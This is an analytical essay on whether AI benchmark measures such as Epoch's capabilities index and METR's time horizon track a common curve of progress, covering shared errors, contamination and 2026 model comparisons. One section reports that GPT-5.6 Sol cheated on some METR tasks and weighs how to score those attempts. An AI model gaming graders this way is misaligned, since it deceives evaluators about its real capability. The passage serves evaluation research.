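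Zhu therefore tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others, using either a simple average or three factors. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, including Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, the average accounted for 77% of the variation and the three factors for 81%. The three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better. However, this advantage appeared only with linear methods, and the average did better with methods based on decision trees. A single score evidently captures most of the differences between these models, and the remaining differences are small and hard to identify.

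How closely scores rise together also depends on which models are compared. Burnell and colleagues studied models from 2021 to early 2023, when some developers had trained their models to follow instructions and others had not. OpenAI's InstructGPT models led on reasoning, while BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, two open models, led on language modelling and were mediocre at the rest. That contrast could disappear once nearly every developer trained models to follow instructions.

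The ADeLe Team, whose rival method rates tasks on 18 predefined abilities, points out that factor analysis detects an ability only if the models differ in it. An ability that almost all of them have, or almost all lack, produces no factor. A single factor therefore does not mean that models have a single ability. The team also thinks that most studies used too narrow a range of tests.

When the data include people as well as models, no single scale can rank them all correctly, because most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. An unofficial version of the ECI that includes human test-takers has four axes, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than a single axis does. But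 only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs found different axes until its builders added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family usually improve.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as developers specialise, which would make the measures less likely to follow a common curve. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. However, each group had only seven models, and the earlier group included much weaker ones, such as Llama 2. A wide spread of ability makes a general factor look stronger.

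He also removed the first component and found that the remaining correlations between tests averaged −0.24, which he interprets as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But removing the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves correlations of −0.25, so the average is not evidence for or against such a trade-off.

### One ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In his "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. But developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

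The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Language models, by contrast, learned mainly to predict the next word of text from the web, and soon beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Current benchmark scores would look much the same whether the abilities they measure were related or not. In both cases, scores would rise together, and the first component would be large and have only positive weights. Adjusting for release date does little to distinguish the two cases. A company that spends more than its rivals on training for coding, mathematics and computer use will release a model that beats its contemporaries at all three, even if the three abilities are unrelated. The correlation that remains after the adjustment could therefore reflect differences in training budgets.

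The explanations lead to different predictions for a new kind of task that no developer has trained for. If the deep explanation is right, a model's general score should predict its score on the new task from the start, and each generation of models should do better even if nobody works on the task. If the contingent explanation is right, scores on the new task should have little relation to the general score and stay roughly flat until developers begin to train for it. The truth may well lie in between, in which case it would be useful to measure how much scores on untargeted tasks rise with a 10-point gain on the ECI.

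Burnham suggests looking for an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are. One round of testing would not be enough, because a developer that trains on more topics is more likely to have covered something close to the new task by accident. Testing several generations of models before anyone targets the task would be more convincing.

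WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, comes fairly close to such a test. Its weight in Burnham's first component was 0.26, about the same as for many coding and mathematics benchmarks, so models that are better in general are also better at WeirdML. Yet progress on its second version did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. These results hint that general ability carries over to new tasks, but that some of the recent speedup does not.

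Burnham counts Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries, to be stronger evidence. Much of that spending would be unnecessary if skills carried over freely. But the data could still be producing wide improvements, and people outside the companies cannot easily tell whether it is.

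Even in the contingent world, Burnham expects broad progress to continue for as long as growth and investment fund it, because developers can keep adding tasks to their training. But developers would have to pay for each benchmark gain separately. A forecaster could extend the ECI's trend to the kinds of work developers are paying to improve, but would have little reason to extend it to work nobody is training for.

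## When is agreement between the measures misleading?

Agreement between two measures supports a hypothesis only to the extent that they would be unlikely to agree if it were false. Two newspapers with the same story are better evidence than one, unless both copied it from the same news agency. The ECI and METR's time horizon both show a speed-up in 2024, but the more likely they were to do so without a real speed-up in AI capability, the weaker the evidence from their agreement.

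### How much a second measure adds

Suppose a measure shows a speed-up with probability 0.8 if one happened and 0.38 if it didn't. Seeing a speed-up then multiplies the odds that it was real by 0.8 / 0.38, or 2.1. If a second measure has the same probabilities and independent errors, seeing a speed-up on both multiplies the odds by 4.4. If the two measures have identical errors, the second always repeats the first, so seeing a speed-up on both multiplies the odds by only 2.1.

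| Errors of the two measures | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.4 | 82% |
| Half shared | 2.7 | 73% |
| Identical | 2.1 | 68% |

In the middle row, the second measure repeats the first one's result half the time and is independent otherwise. Even this partial dependence removes most of the benefit of using a second measure.

Both probabilities are assumptions. The 0.8 is only a plausible figure. The 0.38 is the average false-positive rate of the detection method that Ho and colleagues built for their index, and the rate for the time horizon could be quite different. The 0.38 also leaves out the errors that matter most here, which are those shared between measures. Random noise in one measure has little to do with noise in another, but a change in what benchmarks test, or in how developers train for them, could affect several measures at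 once. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from artificial data in which benchmark difficulty rose in a straight line, so none of the false positives came from a sudden change in the benchmarks.

Shared errors also limit what a large collection of benchmarks can show. Suppose n measures are equally noisy and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent measures:

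effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

The original ECI fit used 38 benchmarks, and METR's time horizon brings the total to 39 measures. If the errors of each pair correlate at 0.5, the 39 measures count as about two independent ones, because 39 / (1 + 38 × 0.5) = 1.95.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 measures | 39 measures | 390 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 39 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
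| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is 0.5, ten times as many benchmarks add almost nothing. A few benchmarks with different kinds of error would help much more.

In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the measures' errors, not their scores, so Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmark rankings can't be used for it. Calculating ρ would require knowing the models' true capabilities, so in practice researchers can only judge it from how the measures work.

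### Agreement between different methods

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method of measuring it. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a test is reliable, but showing that it is valid requires agreement between very different methods.

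In one of their examples, classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. But the ratings and test results for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, so the ratings seem to have agreed with one another mostly because they were all produced by the same method.

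Campbell and Fiske asked for evidence of both convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that a test does not correlate too highly with tests of other traits. One test of social intelligence lacked discriminant validity because what it measured could not be told apart from general mental ability. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.31 to 0.48 with parts of a mental-alertness test that used similar formats.

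Checking for both convergent and discriminant validity takes at least two traits and two methods. For AI, the traits could be coding and legal drafting, and the methods could be automated grading and expert review. Existing comparisons cover only some of these combinations, because the ECI, SWE-bench and the time horizon all rely mainly on automated grading. One important difference between the time horizon and the ECI is that only the horizon uses human completion times. These two measures are more independent than the ECI and the SWE-ECI, which share benchmarks. They also pass a modest discriminant test, since Claude models have longer horizons than their index scores imply. But their methods are still far from the "maximally different" ones Campbell and Fiske had in mind.

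The distinction between trait and method depends on the purpose of the test. Success on tasks that a program can check is the trait itself for a company that wants to automate such tasks, but for someone interested in general capability, the restriction to checkable tasks is part of the method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written for the framework's 65th anniversary, still lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the obstacles to using it.

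The philosopher William Wimsatt used the term "pseudo-robustness" for agreement between methods that only appear independent. His 1981 example was a set of mathematical models in biology which all implied that natural selection between groups rarely matters. The models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003, however, that when nobody knows whether the instruments work, several consistent results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than single results from several, because the consistency also raises confidence in the instrument. One measure that has passed many checks may therefore be more useful than a varied set of untested ones.

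### Training for the kind of task

The most important source of shared error is probably training aimed at coding and mathematics tasks that programs can grade. Programs also grade most of the tasks behind all three measures, so if progress on other work is slower, the measures will agree but all overstate the general pace of progress.

The published trends may give developers a reason to target these tasks. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a post by someone who made one of the tasks in METR's suite, argues that AI companies explicitly try to score higher on the time-horizon graph, and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress. The post compares the graph to Moore's law, the decades-long trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which chip companies treated as a rate they had to match. This is one insider's opinion, offered without data. If it is right, a smooth trend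 partly reflects companies' efforts to stay on it, so its smoothness is weaker evidence of an underlying law.

Developers can also prepare a model for a type of question without showing it any question from the test. For example, they might add question-and-answer templates to the training text, or choose training data by how much it raises benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task, and they don't consider it cheating.

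They measured the effect on 56 open base models, which are models without further training to follow instructions. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level mathematics problems. They fitted this equation to each:

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is the computation used in training, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

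The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

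This result probably reflects newer models having learned the multiple-choice format rather than having memorised the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU, so their advantage depended on the format.

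This error makes progress look faster than it is as long as newer models are better prepared than older ones. At least some of the progress is real, because scores still rose with training computation after every model had the same preparation. The error also can't speed up a trend indefinitely, since a model that already knows a format well gains little from more practice.

Uneven preparation, by contrast, makes rankings agree less. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained 61 small open models for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With this training, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on 88%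 of pairs on average, up from 76%.

Preparing models for tests can make benchmarks show more similar rates of progress but rank models less consistently. If each new generation is better prepared for every test, all the scores rise faster together. But developers prepare more for some tests than for others, so models of similar age rank differently from one test to another. Differences in ranking therefore don't show that the benchmarks' trends are free of shared errors.

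### Does reasoning training have the same problem?

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained further to solve mathematics problems. Among models with 7 billion parameters, the further-trained versions' published scores were about 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same additional training, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In the second stage, the model was rewarded for whichever answer it gave most often. After this training, the gap almost vanished.

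When models practised on half of the benchmark's questions, they did about as well on the other half, so memorised answers probably don't explain their scores. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from reasoning training reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

The results can also be read less sceptically. The preparation was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have taught the base models what the other versions had already learned. The base models could therefore have caught up even if earlier training had made the other versions more capable. Some models also kept their lead, including versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a stronger model. All of these models are far smaller than those that set the frontier trends.

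Some gains from training reflect more than familiarity with a test's format or source material. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well models write instructions for practical procedures, and found evidence against the explanations that further training improved results by teaching the format or by having models memorise source pages. When the same training was applied to earlier and later stages of one model, the gains depended on how much the model had already learned, whereas a format alone should have been easier to pick up early.

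### Other errors that measures can share

Contamination of SWE-bench Verified also affects the ECI, which uses its scores. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for contamination in two models built on Meta's LLaMA by searching their training data for examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Alpaca's data contained none, and Alpaca scored 3.1% better than LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33, and Vicuna scored 10.6% better. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that contamination raised Vicuna's score.

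Developers now look for this kind of overlap themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems from Terminal-Bench, GSM8K and ten other benchmark groups, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. This check can find copied problems, but it isn't designed to remove the general benefit of practising command-line tasks before a command-line test.

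The measures also share errors from two other sources, the extra computation that newer models use when answering and better harnesses. Ho and colleagues say that the external scores in their data generally do not come from one harness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends listing every setting that stayed fixed in a comparison, which is rarely possible for scores from many sources. These gains may reasonably count as progress in what the best available system can do, but they make the trend too steep as a measure of how fast the models themselves are improving. METR controls its own harness, so its time horizon is less exposed to harness-related error than the other measures are, though extra computation still affects it.

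The choice of benchmarks can also distort trends. Testers write benchmarks that current models fail but that future models might pass, and Epoch AI prefers unsaturated ones for its index. A benchmark on which every model still scores near zero does little to separate models. The measured pace therefore depends mostly on tasks that models are in the middle of learning, which probably makes progress look faster than it is across all tasks. Selection could also hide a real acceleration if testers responded to it by writing benchmarks that covered a much wider range of difficulty, because scores might then rise steadily.

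Some ECI inputs come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include unflattering results too. The effect on the trend is uncertain. Epoch used developers' reports mainly to fill in scores on older benchmarks, so selective reporting could inflate early models' scores more than recent ones and make progress look slower. METR runs its own evaluations, so selective reporting can't easily explain the agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon.

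| Source of error | Measures most affected | Likely effect on measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| Training on verifiable tasks | All three | Faster than on other work |
| Training on the test format | All three, to an unknown degree | Faster while preparation improves |
| Contamination | SWE-bench and the ECI | Faster if newer models remember more |
| More computation and better harnesses | All three, the horizon somewhat less | Faster |
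| Selection of benchmarks | All three | Probably faster, but could hide a speed-up |
| Selective reporting | SWE-bench and the ECI | Uncertain |

Most of these errors push in the same direction, so averaging the measures would not cancel them out.

### Was the 2024 speed-up an artefact?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that a change in the tests could have produced the 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. In the ECI fit, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on extreme values.

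METR's task suite similarly combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single software actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer jobs with many steps. Lewis found that progress on the suite sped up at about the time models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

Long tasks can separate models more sharply than short ones because one mistake may spoil the whole job. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a job with ten steps that must all succeed rises from 35% to 60%. The gain on the whole job is about five times as large as the gain on a single step in percentage points, and about 1.4 times as large in logits, the units of METR's curve.

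Consistent with this explanation, changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes in METR's data lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. A model that does better should not have a shorter horizon. But METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, and removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis also points to WeirdML, the benchmark on which Epoch found no acceleration. It separates models less sharply than newer benchmarks do, and because it is a single benchmark, no switch from old tests to new ones could bend its trend.

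He calls the analysis "far from conclusive" because the same facts fit other explanations. The ECI's correction for steeper benchmarks may have worked. Older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes only because most models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them.

The artefact would have to be large to explain the whole speed-up in the ECI. The index rose 1.85 times as fast after its breakpoint, so the artefact would have to inflate each year's gains after the break by 85% relative to those before it. At the low end of Epoch's interval, 30% would be enough. A smaller artefact could still explain part of the speed-up.

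Another distortion in METR's scale may have made any late acceleration look smaller. Fithian found a range of task lengths in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult, and the best models had largely crossed it by the time of o1. If capability was improving steadily, horizons should therefore have grown more slowly after o1. Instead, the horizon of OpenAI's models doubled about every 226 days from GPT-4 to o1 and about every 129 days from o1 to GPT-5. That is hard to explain unless progress really sped up somewhat, at least on software tasks.

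Reasoning training is also a plausible common cause. We know independently of benchmark trends that developers changed how they trained models at about the time progress appeared to speed up. In Epoch AI's comparison of curves, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. If the speed-up came only from a bend in the scale at a certain score, non-reasoning models should have sped up too when they reached it. This result is good evidence against the claim that the tests exaggerated everyone's progress equally, but weaker evidence against the claim that newer benchmarks favour what reasoning models do well, since that would also put the two groups on different lines.

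The two explanations could both be true. Reasoning training could have improved models, and testers could have responded with benchmarks that showed the improvement especially clearly. The speed-up would then be real, but the factor of 1.85 would be too high.

### Real causes that are narrower than they look

Even a real common cause may not raise capability broadly. Reasoning training could have made models better at most work that takes careful thought, or only at work that resembles the verifiable tasks they were trained on. It could also have raised test scores with little effect on anything else, as Wang and Heckel suspect for some small models. That is unlikely to fully explain the gains in coding, because the maintainers in METR's study, who judged patches without using the automated tests, also saw improvement. But they judged only patches, so their judgements are not evidence of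 improvement beyond coding.

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon cannot establish whether the improvement was broad or limited to verifiable tasks either. Suppose each measure would show a speed-up with probability 0.8 in both cases. Seeing a speed-up on both then leaves the odds of a broad improvement, relative to a narrow one, unchanged. Adding ten more coding and mathematics benchmarks with the same property would not change the odds either.

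A measure can help distinguish broad improvement from narrow improvement only if it would probably give different results in the two cases. Suppose tasks graded by experts would show a speed-up with probability 0.8 if the improvement was broad and 0.38 if it was narrow. A speed-up would then multiply the odds of a broad improvement by 2.1, while no speed-up would reduce them to about a third of what they were.

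## Where have the measures disagreed?

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The two models have nearly the same ECI, but METR estimates that the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 is almost twice as long as that of GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 155.6 | 155.9 |
| 50% time horizon | 11 hours 59 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes |
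| 80% time horizon | 1 hour 10 minutes | 47 minutes |

At 5 ECI points per doubling, the difference in 50% horizons corresponds to 4.4 points, or nearly four months of progress at the frontier. Yet Opus 4.6 scores 0.3 points lower on the index.

Noise could explain this disagreement. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes GPT-5.3-Codex's 6.5 hours. Even if METR knew GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon exactly, the gap between the two models would be only about 1.4 standard errors. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 also fell from 14.5 hours in February to 12 hours after METR revised its analysis. The gap is smaller at 80% success, where the horizons are shorter and the suite has plenty of tasks of about that length.

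Chance may not fully explain the gap, though. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unlucky selection of tasks would tend to shift both horizons in the same direction, which probably makes the comparison more reliable than it appears from the separate intervals. The gap also fits earlier Claude models, whose horizons were longer than expected from their index scores. GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI built it for coding, did no better on METR's tasks than GPT-5.2 did in December, with a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes.

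GPT-5.3-Codex's lead of 0.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either model's ECI, so the index doesn't clearly rank it first. The pair is therefore little evidence against even the weakest form of agreement, that the measures put models in the same order. Both models came out on the same day, so comparing them can't show whether the measures move at the same pace.

### Claude Mythos Preview

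Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, on 7 April. It scored far above the company's earlier trend on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates from Anthropic of the increase in slope. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, with a breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

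The estimates differ so much because they spread one jump over different lengths of time. Anthropic later put Mythos 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. Those extra points add about 16 points a year to the slope if spread over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and about 35 if spread over the two months since Opus 4.6. Both figures depend on a single model, so they are weak evidence about pace. It is safer to say that Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

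Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only 1 point above the same line, possibly because it was a smaller model. Todd points out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's claims, judged Mythos to be near trend on the ECI. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos that spring, so outsiders estimated one by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. Todd guessed that the two indices gave different impressions because Anthropic's contained more coding and agentic tasks. But as a reader pointed out, a different mix of benchmarks could not explain the difference, because the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores.

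The disagreement may have arisen because Anthropic compared Mythos with its own earlier models, whereas the ECI trend runs through the best models from all companies. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the frontier would have reached about 159 by April 2026. Mythos's converted score was close to that, at about 161. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Anthropic could rise well above its own trend by catching up with the frontier.

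A difference in scale may also have made Mythos look stronger. Todd had heard that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, while Epoch sets the June version to 130 and gives the October version 134.3. If Anthropic also fixed GPT-5 at 150, the October version and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on its index but 15.7 apart on Epoch's. Every slope on Anthropic's index would then be about 27% steeper than on Epoch's scale, and a score of 161 would correspond to about 158.6 on Epoch's. The ratio between two slopes on Anthropic's index would not change.

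METR could not settle the question because it could establish only that Mythos's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours. Forecasters instead estimated the horizon from Anthropic's index. Forecasting AI Futures doubled Opus 4.6's 12 hours 2.86 times and got 87 hours, while AB Statistical Consulting's line gave about 40 hours. Because both estimates come from Anthropic's index, neither is evidence that the time horizon agrees with it.

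The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos scored above AISI's earlier trend on cyber-security tasks. Disclosures of software vulnerabilities are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to look for such flaws, so the count reflects how hard people searched as well as how capable the model was.

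All of these results put Mythos ahead of the models before it, but they don't show a common pace of progress, at least between cyber security and general capability. An unusual jump in cyber skills is compatible with an ordinary gain on the ECI, because one field can move faster than the index as a whole. The gap between Anthropic's trend and the industry's is a difference between two groups of models, though an analyst could mistake it for a disagreement between two measures.

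### Anthropic's pace after Mythos

By autumn Anthropic had more models to test, including some unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used their scores to examine whether progress had sped up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public case relies heavily on Anthropic's index. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts the rates at about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after.

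The unreleased models are important to this result because they make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. As Zvi notes, someone who saw only the public models could argue this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October.

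*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a combination of a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. That slope would be about 24 points a year instead of 29.

According to Globaia, METR's estimate also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR offers two interpretations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, part of its faster growth was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores were too high, and 1.4 understates the acceleration.

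A rough calculation suggests that catching up does not explain most of the increase in Anthropic's slope. A company that closed a 4-point gap in a year would gain 4 points more than the frontier did, but Anthropic's slope rose by about 14 points a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although Todd had considered an unusually large training run one of the most likely explanations for Mythos itself.

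The public index now shows some acceleration too. Globaia's chart of Epoch's data puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5 about 15 months earlier. That is a rise of 19 points a year, 1.4 times Epoch's earlier estimate of 14. The match with METR's lower figure could be a coincidence, because much of the rise came in a single jump in November and Epoch had just changed the index's method.

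Whether the right figure is 1.4 or 1.9 matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts, because the policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

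In this case the measures disagree about pace, and the time horizon can't resolve the disagreement because METR's task suite was too easy for these models during most of the period. METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's index focuses on verifiable tasks, and the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration. But the index has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact, which would understate it.

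### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

The time horizon depends on what counts as completing a task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. METR did not consider the results robust.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes four honestly, fails four and cheats on two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks. If the analyst excludes the two cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon equals the tasks' length. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer. METR had few tasks above 16 hours to constrain the upper end of the curve, so modest changes in success rates could move the horizon a long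 way.

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure reflects what a user would get, but the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for fooling the grader. Dropping the attempts is neutral only if the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder for it than the others. A model may well cheat most on tasks it would otherwise fail, and dropping those attempts would then overstate the horizon.

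The range from 11.3 to 270 hours covers 4.6 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that is 23 ECI points, or more than a year and a half of frontier progress. The ranking also depends on the rule, since 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Opus 4.6 and 71 hours would put it far ahead. The horizon is too uncertain for these results to confirm or refute a common curve.

### Other kinds of task

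In METR's 2025 comparison of fields, time horizons differed widely but grew at similar rates, which is consistent with fields progressing at a common pace, some behind others. For example, if horizons in two fields both double every four months and one is 64 times as long as the other, the weaker field stays six doublings, or two years, behind. Forecasters who converted ECI scores into hours would need a different formula for each field, but could use similar slopes.

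Even when fields progress at similar rates, small differences in doubling time grow into large differences in horizon. If two fields start with the same horizon, and one doubles every four months while the other doubles every six, the first horizon will be twice as long as the second after one year and eight times as long after three. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that recent progress has been much faster in some domains than in others, which people in the field call "jaggedness".

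Models have made little progress on some abilities, even while doing well on very long coding jobs. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. As of July 2026, Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from one game to the next. In late June, it had launched MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models work on their own, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model scored 56%.

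The EBR-bench result counts against the claim that one general cause improves all abilities together. If general capability governed learning from experience as it seems to govern mathematics and coding, several years of rapid gains on the ECI should have produced some visible improvement in it. The result doesn't show that the measures rise at different rates, because EBR-bench covers only one game and was too new to have a long series of scores to compare with the ECI's trend.

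METR found similar weaknesses in tasks that require judgement. For its November 2026 update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some other capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

A score of zero is hard to interpret because a model can improve a lot before its first success. On the logistic curve, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 91%, but a test with a few dozen attempts would probably show no successes before or after. Judgement could therefore be improving at the usual pace from a much lower level, or hardly improving at all. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up with reasoning models, which is better evidence of a difference in pace because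 models already score well above zero on that benchmark.

### Real research tasks and software releases

The most direct challenge to a common pace comes from the tasks that people inside AI companies give to models. Naam compared company data on this work with forecasts based on METR's chart. The horizon at 80% success on real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. In an earlier analysis, he judged that the horizon was flat from January to July.

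Over six months, the time horizon should lengthen about 2.6 times at the ECI's pace of 14 points a year, or about four times at METR's post-2024 pace. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so models might have started at a lower level on it, but a constant disadvantage would not slow their improvement. On Naam's reading, the claim about pace fails even for software and research, the fields where benchmark progress has been fastest.

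The task mix could also have flattened the line. METR gives every model much the same tasks, whereas researchers at a company choose which tasks to give a model. As models improve, researchers may stop giving them simple four-hour jobs and start giving them vague ones that take just as long. The models would then be doing harder work while the measured horizon stayed the same. Running older and newer models on one fixed sample of real tasks would show how much of the flatness comes from the changing task mix.

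Naam's conclusion also uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and its estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Both could be right if benchmark progress sped up while progress on messy work did not. In that case, the common curve would be seriously unreliable for predicting when AI will automate research.

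Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much people produce with AI, rather than what AI can do. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test the product and fix the problems they find, and faster coding does not by itself shorten those steps.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect of the other steps can be. Suppose coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, becomes 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changes. The number of releases in a given time then rises by this factor:

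release speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / 2.8)

The result is 1.3 when s is 36%, so a 180% rise in coding would be compatible with a 30% rise in releases if coding made up about a third of the work. This is only an illustration, because more coding activity is not necessarily faster coding, and "up to 180%" is the top of a range.

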